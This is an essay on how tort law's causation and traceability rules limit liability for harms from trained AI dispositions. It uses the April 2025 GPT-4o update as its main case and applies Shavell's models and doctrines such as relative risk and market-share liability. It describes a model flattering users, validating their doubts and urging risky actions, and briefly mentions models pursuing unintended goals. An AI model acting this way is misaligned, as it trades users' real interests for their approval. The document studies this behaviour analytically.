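# Causation and traceability as limits on tort liability for harms from AI dispositions

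## What tort law requires and what an AI disposition is

Tort law lets people sue for money when someone else's wrongful conduct injures them. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists its purposes as compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Deterrence currently matters most for artificial intelligence, because American regulators have little power to check the most capable models before release. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the existing regulation anemic and expects tort law to govern the field largely by default until something better arrives.

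For lawsuits to deter harmful conduct, someone has to know of an injury, find a defendant and prove that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. Proving causation is routine when a car hits a pedestrian, but it is much harder when the harm comes from a tendency that an AI model picked up in training and shows in only some conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot, produced an unusually well-documented example of such a tendency. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday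 it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains it as the pursuit of human approval above all else, in which the model makes its answers look better to the people judging them without improving the answers.

OpenAI wrote no code instructing GPT-4o to flatter users. Ramakrishnan contrasts ordinary software, in which human programmers specify each function, with a modern AI model, which consists of a vast array of numbers set during training that people largely cannot interpret. In one stage of training, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores its responses against several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that users' ratings can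 favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That process produced a disposition, which is a trained model's tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have yet occurred. It shows up as the rate at which the model behaves that way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old GPT-4o endorsed a reckless plan in 3 of every 100 conversations in which a user proposed one, and that the April version did so in 9. Someone comparing thousands of conversations would see the difference, but someone with a single transcript would not, because the old version would have produced a few just like it.

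Some dispositions are also latent, either because the conditions that trigger the behaviour are rare or because its effects look like ordinary events. In the first case, a model might flatter only users who have come back every night for a month, which a short trial would miss. In the second, the behaviour may occur all the time, but its effects are hard to identify because people also quit jobs, quarrel with relatives and ignore doctors for reasons unrelated to chatbots. GPT-4o's agreeableness was latent mainly in the second way. Users and staff noticed the tone within days, but it would have been hard to distinguish a bad decision that resulted from it from one with another cause.

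### A negligence suit, element by element

In a hypothetical case, a man with epilepsy tells ChatGPT on 26 April that he feels well and plans to stop his medication. The reply praises him for trusting his own judgement. He stops the medication, and ten days later he has a seizure on the stairs and breaks his hip. He sues OpenAI for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

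He must first show that OpenAI owed him a duty, which is fairly easy for a broken hip. As an analysis in Lawfare explains, a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, even if they have no contract with it.

Breach depends on what OpenAI did before the launch, and the man has an advantage over most plaintiffs because the company published a post-mortem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers had reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. No pre-launch evaluation measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and OpenAI's written behaviour guidelines discourage it. The company launched anyway and later called that the wrong decision. A jury could find this careless, or it could accept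 that good test results outweighed a vague unease. OpenAI's later admission does not settle what reasonable care required on 24 April. Other plaintiffs would have to obtain such facts from the developer during litigation. Ramakrishnan thinks that a victim of really egregious behaviour by a model would probably find enough evidence, but that the cost of the search lowers the settlements such victims can expect and may stop some of them from suing.

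The man must next show factual causation, meaning that his injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, state this as a but-for test. The act has to be necessary for the outcome but need not be sufficient, so the man's own decision to stop his pills does not by itself defeat the claim. However, the act in question is the careless launch, and without it he would have been talking to the earlier GPT-4o. He must therefore show that the earlier version would have answered differently, which depends on how often it behaved that way, and that he would have heeded the different answer. If each is 70 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that both hold is 49 per cent, which on a strict reading falls just short of "probably". If he had already thrown the pills away on Friday, his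 claim fails regardless of what the model told him on Saturday.

Proximate cause is a separate requirement that limits liability to injuries closely enough connected to the risk that made the conduct wrongful. Courts often test for it by asking whether the injury was foreseeable. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that the difficulty for AI is how broadly to describe the risk. Experts constantly warn that models may pursue goals other than those people gave them, so that general type of failure is foreseeable, but the particular failure usually is not. Lior wants courts to use the broad description because, she argues, a narrow one would always let developers claim that they could not have foreseen the exact misbehaviour. She concedes that it is unclear what courts will do.

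OpenAI's post-mortem would help both sides. It lists mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among the concerns that a sycophantic model raises. It also says that using the model for deeply personal advice had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. Lior's position seems right for the man on the stairs, whose injury is close to the risks OpenAI named. But the position has a limit, because if the risk is described broadly enough, every harm from a chatbot is foreseeable and the requirement excludes nothing.

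Finally, the law must recognise the injury. A broken hip qualifies. If the model had instead encouraged the man to put his savings into a hopeless business, his loss would be purely economic, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses. Claims for emotional injury face similar limits. In Ramakrishnan's example, a negligently built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, who would have no claim against the developer under existing negligence doctrine. These limits matter a good deal for sycophancy, because stoking anger and reinforcing negative emotions will often lead to distress or lost money and only sometimes to physical injury.

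### What strict liability changes

Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. The form most relevant to software is products liability. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff must show that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one in a defective condition, that the plaintiff was injured, and that the defect actually and proximately caused the injury. The man no longer needs to reconstruct OpenAI's launch decision, but he must prove a defect, usually by pointing to a safer feasible design or a failure to meet ordinary safety expectations. He must still prove causation, and it remains nearly as hard to establish what a less agreeable model would have told him.

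He also has to persuade the court that GPT-4o is a product. Courts have traditionally limited products liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, but the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes a recent loosening of that limit. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot's conversations with an underage user, a federal district court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects, such as a lack of age verification, but dismissed the parts that rested on what the chatbot expressed. Sycophancy is hard to classify under this distinction because it resulted from a training choice but reached users only as words.

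*Garcia* will not resolve this because, according to Ramakrishnan, the defendants had agreed by January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service described litigation over health-related AI, which it says includes the chatbot suits, as generally in its early phases and without findings on the merits. There is therefore little evidence for predicting how juries will treat causation.

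### General and specific causation

In toxic substance cases, courts divide factual causation into two questions. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) distinguishes general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused the disease in a particular individual. Studies of groups bear on general causation. That question comes first because, as Rodricks (2006) points out, a plaintiff without convincing evidence of general causation cannot make a reasonably convincing case that the agent caused his own illness.

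The same division applies to a chatbot. The general question is whether an overly agreeable model can lead people to abandon medical treatment, and the specific question is whether it led this man to abandon his. For chemicals, the toxicology chapter of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* divides the specific question further, starting with whether the plaintiff was exposed and whether the timing fits. Even exposure takes some work to establish here, because between Thursday and Tuesday a user might have been using the old GPT-4o, the new one, the new one with Sunday night's corrective instructions, or the old one again. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not publicise it.

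A transcript can resolve much of this difficulty for a plaintiff. If the model wrote that he should stop taking his tablets at once, the exchange serves much like an eyewitness account, and no epidemiological evidence is needed. Causation is harder to prove in the milder and probably more common case where each message was only somewhat warmer than it should have been. The evidence of harm is then a difference between groups of users, and someone has to apply it to one man, often by using the relative risk, which is the injury rate among exposed people divided by the rate among the unexposed. In the example of 3 and 9 endorsements per hundred conversations, about 6 of the 9 are due to the update, but no one can identify which 6.

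### From small lawsuits to safe systems

An optimistic argument about AI risk relies on tort law. Unreliable AI systems will cause small harms well before they cause enormous ones, and the people they injure will sue. These suits will make unreliable systems costly to sell, so developers will focus on making their systems reliable. They will not knowingly deploy a dangerously misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals other than the ones people gave it.

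Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin acted on part of this reasoning in 2025 when they introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let injured people bring products liability claims under federal law. According to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*, the bill is meant to give AI companies a reason to put safety ahead of a fast launch. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the industry already takes some risks seriously and speculates that this is "perhaps partly because of its exposure to tort liability".

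The GPT-4o episode fits the optimistic argument only loosely. A small failure appeared, and OpenAI withdrew the model within days and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. But OpenAI said that user feedback and internal monitoring prompted the withdrawal, and it mentioned no lawsuit. Fear of lawsuits may still have played a part, since a company is unlikely to admit that in a public post-mortem.

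Liability can only put a price on harms that someone brings to a lawyer, and a harm may not get that far for four reasons. The first is that it may be diffuse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the GPT‑4o update had left each of them a little more confident in a poor decision, the total damage could have been large without anyone losing enough to justify the cost of a suit. The second is that the harm may be delayed. Gold and colleagues note that cancers with environmental causes typically develop decades after the first exposure, and Lior expects similarly long delays with some uses of AI, such as AI-assisted gene editing.

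Many agents, human or artificial, may also contribute to a harm, so that no single contribution stands out. The plaintiff in *Garcia* sued both the chatbot's developer and Google, whose language model allegedly underlay the chatbot. Each party's contribution would be harder to identify in a longer chain of firms and programs. Huberman warns that the harmful effects of machines that learn may be impossible to trace to wrongful acts by designers, manufacturers or users.

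People do not always notice when they have been harmed. OpenAI's trial users, for example, liked the sycophantic model. If it talked a user out of apologising to his brother, he would probably remember that as good advice.

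## The argument that liability reaches only traceable failures

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compared controlling dangerous activities by letting victims sue after an injury with having a public authority set safety rules in advance. He argued that the choice depends on whether private parties or the authority know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay in full for the harm they do, whether they might escape suit, and how much each system costs to run. He thought it broadly sensible that society relies on liability for the typical tort but also directly constrains activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

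The argument about AI starts from the chance that an injurer will escape suit. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) says this may happen because victims have difficulty tracing the harm to its source or because the harm is highly dispersed. He associates both problems with health and environmental risks. A class action can pool small claims, but someone still has to notice the loss and show who suffered it.

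In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The socially ideal amount of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But if victims sue only with probability q, the firm minimises x + p(x)qh. (Shavell also caps what the firm can pay at its assets.) A firm that could do $400 million of harm, and whose victims would sue one time in a hundred, therefore takes only the care appropriate to a harm of $4 million.

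In the basic model, firms know exactly how dangerous they are. Shavell relaxes this assumption in an extension and finds that a firm that underestimates its risk falls even further short of the ideal, while one that overestimates it partly closes the gap. Firms seem more likely to underestimate the risk of a failure that neither they nor outsiders can see. OpenAI, for example, had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

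### Proving that the model caused an injury

It is more useful to define q as the chance that a victim both sues and wins, because a suit that is bound to fail deters no more than the absence of a suit. For many AI harms, winning would be harder than suing.

Suppose that ten million people use a chatbot and that 100 in every million would suffer a certain injury each year anyway, such as a seizure after stopping medication, for a total of 1,000 injuries. A new version of the model has a disposition that raises the rate to 140 per million, or 1,400 injuries. The disposition causes 400 of them, but without a transcript or other evidence about individual users, no one can tell which. The chance that the model caused a particular user's injury is 400 in 1,400, or about 29 per cent. A civil plaintiff has to show that the model more likely than not caused the injury, so all 1,400 suits fail and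 the developer pays nothing for the 400 injuries its model caused.

If a worse disposition raises the rate to 250 per million, there are 2,500 injuries, of which 1,500 are extra. The chance that the model caused any given injury is then 60 per cent. All 2,500 injured users can recover in full, including 1,000 whom the model did not hurt.

The general formula is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. It gives 29 per cent at a relative risk of 1.4, exactly 50 per cent at 2 and 60 per cent at 2.5, so a plaintiff who has only group statistics needs a relative risk above 2. A federal court in California held in *Cook v. United States* (1982) that a relative risk above 2 met the plaintiff's burden of proof. The case concerned people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer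 Specific Causation*, a post on a lawyer's blog, lists this ruling among other such cases. Courts have not been unanimous. The same list includes a 1999 decision in which a federal appeals court, hearing claims over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, rejected a trial court's analysis based on the dose that doubles the risk.

The threshold distorts incentives because it can make a firm's expected liability lower or higher than the expected harm from its activity. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, gives the example of an activity that adds a 30 per cent risk of a loss of 1,000, and so an expected harm of 300. Natural causes can produce the same loss, and some accidents have an ambiguous cause. In one version of the example, the activity has a 44 per cent chance of being the cause in the ambiguous cases, so the firm is liable for none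 of them and its expected liability is only 240. In another, the chance is 80 per cent, so the firm is liable for all of them and its expected liability is 350.

In the 44 per cent version, Shavell's firm still pays for most of the harm it does because four fifths of its accidents are clearly attributable to it, whereas no injury is clearly attributable to the chatbot developer. If each injury costs $100,000, a disposition that raises the rate to 140 per million does $40 million of harm and costs the developer nothing, while one that raises it to 250 does $150 million of harm and costs the developer $250 million. Lowering the rate from 250 to 199 would prevent 510 injuries and eliminate the developer's entire liability, so preventing the remaining 990 extra injuries would save it nothing more. Shavell proposes making damages proportional to the probability of causation, so that the developer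 would pay $40 million at a rate of 140 and $150 million at 250.

Whether a disposition's harms escape liability depends heavily on how common such injuries are without it. If the baseline were only 10 injuries per million, the same 40 extra injuries per million would produce a relative risk of 5 and an 80 per cent chance that the model caused a given injury, so causation would be easy to prove. Even when a disposition causes equal numbers of rare and common injuries, therefore, only the rare ones are fairly traceable to it.

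Averaging over all users can also hide a case that plaintiffs could prove. Suppose the model flatters only the one million users who return every night, and all 400 extra injuries fall on them. In that group, 100 injuries would have happened anyway and 500 did happen, so each injured member has an 80 per cent chance of having been hurt by the model. Plaintiffs who knew this could win, but they would lose if they had only the figures for all ten million users.

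### Why a relative risk below 2 does not rule out causation

Epidemiologists have a more basic objection to the calculation. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says experts commonly treat the attributable fraction, the share of cases given by (RR − 1)/RR, as the probability of causation that courts want. He calls this an error so pervasive that precedents and legislation now incorporate it. He had developed the underlying argument with another epidemiologist, James Robins.

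A comparison of injury rates, however, measures only the net number of extra injuries. In the earlier example, the rate rose from 100 to 140 per million. If the agreeable model also prevented 400 injuries, for instance by encouraging people to keep taking their tablets, it must have caused 800 for the total still to reach 1,400. The relative risk remains 1.4, but the true chance that the model caused a given injury is 800 in 1,400, or 57 per cent, so every plaintiff should win.

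Timing can have the same effect. The model might protect nobody, cause 400 extra injuries, and bring forward another 400 by some months within the same year. This second group would not show up in the annual count. The people in it might be owed only small damages, since they would have been injured soon anyway, but the model would still have contributed to 57 per cent of the injuries.

In *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*, the philosopher Alex Broadbent follows Greenland in concluding that a relative risk above 2 is not necessary for proof, except under restrictive biological assumptions that may not hold. According to a passage in Tortini's *Broadbent on the Relative Risk > 2 Argument*, Broadbent holds that sound epidemiological evidence sets a lower bound on the probability of causation. On this view, a relative risk above 2 can prove a case when there is no other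 evidence, but a lower one does not disprove it.

The lawyer who writes Tortini disagrees with much of this. He accepts that objections like Greenland's may be true, but he puts the burden on whoever raises them and points out that researchers can study the relevant subgroup when there is serious evidence that the risk is unevenly distributed. The epidemiology guide by Green and colleagues lists earlier onset of disease as a case in which the doubling rule is unreliable. He replies in Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) that several methods can estimate relative risk within particular periods after first exposure. The guide's first edition, in 1994, was more favourable to the rule, and according to Tortini, defence lawyers in toxic substance cases quickly embraced its apparent endorsement.

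Greenland seems right about the logic, and the reply does not really dispute it. But the reply matters in court because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and cannot meet it by showing only that the true probability might be 57 per cent. The plaintiff needs evidence about whom the model helped, whom it hurt and when, and often only the developer will have the conversations that could provide it. So most of the 1,400 suits would probably fail in practice, though they need not fail in principle.

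### What a developer gains from each precaution

The problem of proof affects which failures a developer chooses to fix. For example, a model might have two failures. One is traceable, meaning that people can notice the harm, tie it to the model and prove the link in court. It causes $100 million of expected harm, and victims recover 80 per cent of that. The other is hidden, meaning that people do not notice the harm or cannot produce the proof courts require. It causes $400 million of expected harm, and victims recover 1 per cent. The developer's expected liability is therefore $80 million for the traceable failure and $4 million for the hidden one.

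The developer can spend $20 million to halve either failure, or $5 million to cut the share of traceable harm that victims trace from 80 to 40 per cent. The second option does not make the model any safer.

| What the developer buys | Cost | Liability saved | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix that halves the traceable failure | $20 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| A fix that halves the hidden failure | $20 million | $2 million | $200 million |
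| A change that halves tracing of the traceable failure | $5 million | $40 million | None |

A developer that cares only about money fixes the traceable failure and leaves the hidden one, even though spending $20 million to fix the hidden one would avert $200 million of harm. The developer would break even on that fix only if victims could trace 10 per cent of the hidden harm instead of 1 per cent, or if courts multiplied damages tenfold in the few cases that succeed.

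Making the traceable failure harder to trace gives the developer the best return of any option. Once tracing has fallen to 40 per cent, expected liability for that failure is $40 million, and halving the failure saves only $20 million, exactly what the fix costs. A developer that would otherwise have made the model safer then has no financial reason to do so.

These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, the savings depend on how strictly courts apply the but-for test. If they apply it strictly, a careless developer pays only for the half of the harm that the fix would have prevented, so fixing the traceable failure still saves $40 million and fixing the hidden one saves $2 million. If a careless developer instead pays for all the harm, the savings rise to $80 million and $4 million, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains. In both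 cases, fixing the hidden failure costs the developer more than it saves.

### Under-deterrence, diversion and concealment

People could draw three different conclusions from this example, and the assumptions they need become more demanding as the conclusions get stronger.

The mildest claim is that liability under-deters hidden failures, which is Shavell's result applied to AI. It assumes that developers respond to expected liability, that victims of hidden failures seldom recover, and that nothing else, such as a regulator, worried employees or customers who test the model themselves, makes up the difference. It does not assume that the developer is cunning. Liability still does some good on this account, since a developer would make any fix to the hidden failure that cost less than $2 million. Someone who accepts only this claim should want to supplement tort law and has no reason to want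 less of it.

The example does not support the stronger conclusion that liability diverts effort away from hidden failures. The hidden fix would save $2 million whether or not victims could sue over the traceable failure, so allowing those suits does not make the fix less worthwhile. Liability would divert effort only if both fixes needed a resource that the developer could not easily expand, such as a small team of specialists, and the developer would otherwise have used that resource on the hidden failure.

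Suppose the developer has one such team, already on salary, which can halve only one of the failures. Suppose also that the developer's managers care somewhat about harm for its own sake and value each dollar of harm averted at five cents. Without liability, they value halving the hidden failure at $10 million and halving the traceable one at $2.5 million, so the team works on the hidden failure. With liability, those values rise to $12 million and $42.5 million, and the team switches. The harm averted falls from $200 million to $50 million, so in this case liability increases total harm by $150 million.

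Developers may rarely be in that position. Ordinary concern for reputation will not put them there, because a failure that nobody notices does it little damage. The managers would have to know and care about the hidden harm. The team would also have to be hard to enlarge, but a $40 million saving would pay for quite a lot of hiring. Diversion is more plausible over a few months, when skilled people are scarce, than over several years.

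The argument's strongest conclusion is that liability rewards developers for making failures hard to trace. Shavell's model cannot establish this, because it treats the probability of suit, q, as the same for every firm and beyond any firm's control. The conclusion holds only if a developer can lower q at little expense and without being penalised by courts, legislatures or customers. A developer might delete conversations sooner, change model versions without keeping a record, or skip a test whose results a plaintiff could later obtain. Some of these steps have legitimate reasons, since quick deletion also protects users' privacy, so a developer could respond to the reward without anyone in the firm intending to hide anything. OpenAI, by contrast, made a failure easier to trace when it published its post-mortem on GPT-4o.

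### When one precaution reduces both kinds of failure

The case for diversion and concealment is much weaker if the two failures have a common cause. Suppose that a single $20 million precaution halves both, saving $42 million in liability and averting $250 million of harm. The developer buys it because of the traceable failure, but it also reduces the hidden one, so no effort is diverted from the hidden failure.

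The incentive to conceal is harder to remove. After the shared precaution, the traceable failure still carries $40 million of expected liability, and the developer could spend $5 million to halve the tracing and save $20 million. But the shared precaution remains worth buying even if the developer cuts tracing first, since it would then save $22 million for $20 million. Concealment in this case leaves victims with less compensation but no longer prevents the fix. A stronger precaution that cut both failures by 90 per cent would remove the incentive to conceal, because the remaining liability for the traceable failure would be $8 million, and spending $5 million to halve the tracing would save only $4 million.

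Liability still under-deters the hidden failure throughout, at least in principle. The developer would refuse to spend $50 million on a shared precaution that would prevent $250 million in harm.

The effect of liability therefore depends largely on whether a developer responds to a lawsuit by changing the disposition or by suppressing its most visible results. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o changed the disposition, so it would have reduced the flattery behind both an abandoned prescription and a quarrel between brothers. A developer could instead have added a filter that blocked any message advising users to stop their medication. That would have removed the cases most likely to reach a lawyer but left the model just as agreeable about everything else. The filter would probably be cheaper and quicker, and liability alone gives developers little reason to do more.

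### Weil's concession about warning shots

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants to use tort law against catastrophic risks from AI, is more optimistic about tracing than the two-failure example suggests. He contrasts AI with greenhouse gases, whose harms are diffuse and hard to trace, and expects that many AI harms will be traceable to a specific system and to the companies that trained and deployed it. He worries more about harm so large that no company could pay for it, or that leaves no working court to order payment. He proposes raising damages in smaller cases, where the company can pay, to account for the catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

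This makes the small cases very important, but Weil concedes that liability could give AI companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots (small early failures that reveal a larger danger) without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He calls this a potential Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to improve the measure itself. A company that responds this way does prevent small accidents, unlike one that only makes harm harder to trace, but it also removes evidence that might have led others to look for the larger danger.

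Weil responds by tying the extra damages closely to what he calls elasticity, the degree to which precautions that reduce the small harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. For the two failures above, the elasticity is zero for a fix that halves only the traceable failure and one for a precaution that halves both. Courts would award larger extra damages where the elasticity was high, so developers would gain most from precautions that reduced both failures. He accepts that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected warning shots to be rare, because it can deter large incidents only when likelier small ones accompany them.

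The formula addresses the right problem but would be hard to apply. A court would need an estimate of how much a given precaution reduces a harm that has not yet happened, and would often have to get it from the developer being sued.

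## The view that courts can adapt their rules on proof

Judges created the rule that a plaintiff must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, and they have loosened it several times when it would have excluded a whole class of people with plausible claims. Some legal scholars expect them to do the same for AI. If they do, many hidden failures could become traceable without new legislation.

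### Judging what the developer did

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that courts can get around most of AI's opacity with tests that look at conduct or outcomes, such as whether a company behaved reasonably, a product's design was defective or a statement was defamatory. None of these tests requires a finding about how the model reached its output. Abraham and Sharkey think such principles can resolve many of the problems with little or no adjustment, including in cases about self-driving cars and chatbots. They disagree with the many tort scholars who, according to Geistfeld in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, have concluded that opacity will ordinarily make it infeasible to prove negligence or a defect. Abraham and Sharkey find it harder to decide whether one liability rule should cover all AI, but they would prefer different rules for different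 uses.

Abraham was once more pessimistic. According to Ramakrishnan, Abraham and Robert Rabin argued in 2019 that the complexity of automated vehicles would put "overwhelming stress" on the premises of traditional tort analysis.

Ramakrishnan thinks that worry was probably overblown even for cars, and he compares an opaque model to the human mind. When someone sues an employer for negligent hiring or supervision, the court looks at evidence such as overall accident rates and how well the employer trained its staff, and nobody has to explain what happened in the employee's brain. For GPT-4o, a jury could similarly consider the lack of a test for sycophancy and the expert testers' unease without knowing anything about the model's internal numbers. Ramakrishnan would also let juries infer carelessness from an obviously wrong performance, under a version of the malfunction doctrine.

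The comparison works well for breach but less well for causation. A plaintiff has to show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. If a developer was at fault for skipping a test, the plaintiff must show that the test would have changed what the developer released. Weil thinks this difficulty favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the breach is clear, and he regards asbestos litigation as the most important example in practice.

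His most striking example is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain chose not to try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had not been seen for more than five hours. The court ordered full damages, although it could have denied recovery for lack of proof that a search would have saved him. Ramakrishnan adds that judges can be this lenient because a jury usually decides breach and causation together, in a single verdict.

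Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, gives a theoretical reason for flexible rules on proof. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the defendant's negligence, so all evidence of causation is circumstantial, even when a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. Negligence is also always some evidence of causation, because conduct is negligent only if it unreasonably raises a risk. But negligence alone is seldom enough to prove causation. For example, proof that a driver was ten miles an hour over the limit does not ordinarily show that speeding caused the collision.

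### The heeding presumption

In a suit over a missing warning, the plaintiff must show that he would have acted differently if he had been warned, which is often guesswork. Some courts therefore presume that he would have heeded a warning. Ramakrishnan cites *Payne v. Soft Sheen Products*, a 1985 District of Columbia decision, and says that such doctrines let plaintiffs reach a jury on fairly weak evidence of causation.

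This could help the man with epilepsy, whose case for causation fell just short at 49 per cent. If a court presumed that he would have heeded a more cautious reply, he would have to show only that the earlier GPT-4o would have given one, which was 70 per cent likely. The court would have to extend the presumption from warnings about a product to advice given by a product.

The presumption would not help the 1,400 injured users in the earlier example, of whom the model hurt 400, because their difficulty is showing that the model contributed to their injuries at all.

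### The causal-link rule

Judge Guido Calabresi's opinion in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) concerns Patricia Zuchowicz, whose prescription from a naval hospital in Connecticut came with instructions to take 1,600 milligrams a day of Danocrine, an endometriosis drug. That was twice the maximum dose. She took it for a month and then took half as much for about two more months. In October 1989 doctors diagnosed primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and fatal lung condition, and she died in 1991. The government admitted negligence and contested only causation. Her husband, who continued the suit, could not offer epidemiological evidence because so few people had ever taken such a dose.

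Calabresi split the causal question in two. The first question was whether Danocrine caused the illness at all. A lung specialist testified that it did, because her symptoms began soon after she started the drug and he had excluded the other drugs known to cause the disease. Calabresi held that this testimony was enough. The second question was whether the overdose was responsible or the normal dose would also have made her ill.

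For the second part he relied on what scholars call the causal-link rule, which Ramakrishnan quotes. Under that rule, if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular type of accident, and an accident of that type happens, a court or jury may find that the negligence caused it.

A chatbot case has the same two parts. The man with epilepsy must show that ChatGPT led him to stop his tablets, and that the carelessly launched version was responsible, since an earlier one might have said the same. The rule would help with the second part. If OpenAI was careless to launch a model that might validate reckless plans, and the model validated one, the man could reach a jury without proving how often the old version did so. But he would still need ordinary proof of the first part, and the 1,400 suits fail for lack of it. Zuchowicz's doctor could exclude the other known drug causes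 of a very rare disease, whereas people with epilepsy stop taking their medication for many reasons.

The rule also requires an established breach and an injury of the expected kind. The American government admitted its breach, but a developer will usually deny one, and may be right to do so if no reasonable company would have tested for the disposition. The rule does not apply if the injury is of a kind that nobody had associated with flattery.

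The rule is controversial even in its original setting. Abraham wonders whether the evidence in *Zuchowicz* was sufficient, since no one had ever known Danocrine to cause the disease, and his impression is that many torts scholars are sceptical too. As well as considering the strength of the circumstantial evidence, he would ask whether conventional proof was impossible, whether there was any other meaningful candidate cause, and whether the defendant had refuted the plaintiff's choice of reference class, the group into which the case is sorted.

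The 1,400 users could probably show that conventional proof is impossible. However, their injuries have an obvious alternative cause, because 1,000 of them would have been injured anyway. The parties could also dispute which reference class to use, since the chance that the model caused an injury was 29 per cent among all users but 80 per cent among those who came back every night. Abraham says judges often have only intuition to guide them in such choices.

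He traces this kind of inference to *Reynolds v. Texas & Pacific Railway*, in which a passenger hurrying to a delayed train at two in the morning fell on a station's unlit stairs. The Supreme Court of Louisiana held the railway liable because its negligence "greatly multiplies" the chances of such an accident. A disposition that raises the injury rate by 40 per cent hardly multiplies the chances of injury to that degree.

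### Making the defendant disprove causation

Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to the defendant. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court required the defendants to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. As Ramakrishnan notes, the court justified this by the parties' relative culpability and the plaintiffs' difficulty in proving causation. A lifeguard would have been a witness, so the motel's breach helped cause the lack of evidence.

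Whether this would help the 1,400 users depends on what a relative risk of 1.4 means. On the usual calculation, the chance that the model did not cause a given injury is 71 per cent, so the developer could meet its burden with the same figure that now defeats the plaintiffs' claims. But Greenland's argument implies that the remaining 29 per cent is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. If a court accepted that, the developer would have to produce further evidence from its stored conversations, which seems a reasonable demand.

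The drawback is that a developer without such evidence would have to pay for all 1,400 injuries. At $100,000 each, it would owe $140 million for a model that caused $40 million of harm. Burden shifting is therefore still all-or-nothing, like the ordinary rule, but the developer bears the errors instead of the plaintiffs.

### Market-share liability

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) arose from DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and the daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court let them recover from companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each paying in proportion to its sales.

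Lior thinks market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms may take years to appear. She also thinks the prospect of such liability would encourage companies to track the products they distribute. But she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine outside the DES cases, partly because it requires interchangeable products.

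This requirement is a serious obstacle because two models can use much the same technology and still have different dispositions, as two versions of GPT-4o did within one week. Suppose three chatbots with ten million users in total cause different numbers of extra injuries, and the victims cannot tell which chatbot they used.

| Chatbot | Users | Extra injuries per million users | Extra injuries caused | Extra injuries paid for by market share |
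|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 million | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| B | 3 million | 40 | 120 | 126 |
| C | 2 million | 150 | 300 | 84 |

The company with the harmless chatbot pays for half the injuries, and the company with the worst one pays for 84 of the 300 it caused. If the maker of C prevented 100 injuries, it would pay for only 20 fewer. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the economic literature, credits Marino with showing that this weakness exists even when the products do not differ. Each firm bears the full cost of its precautions but shares the savings with its competitors. A court could adjust the shares for how dangerous each chatbot was, but it would then need to know the three injury rates, and what each company paid would depend much less on market share.

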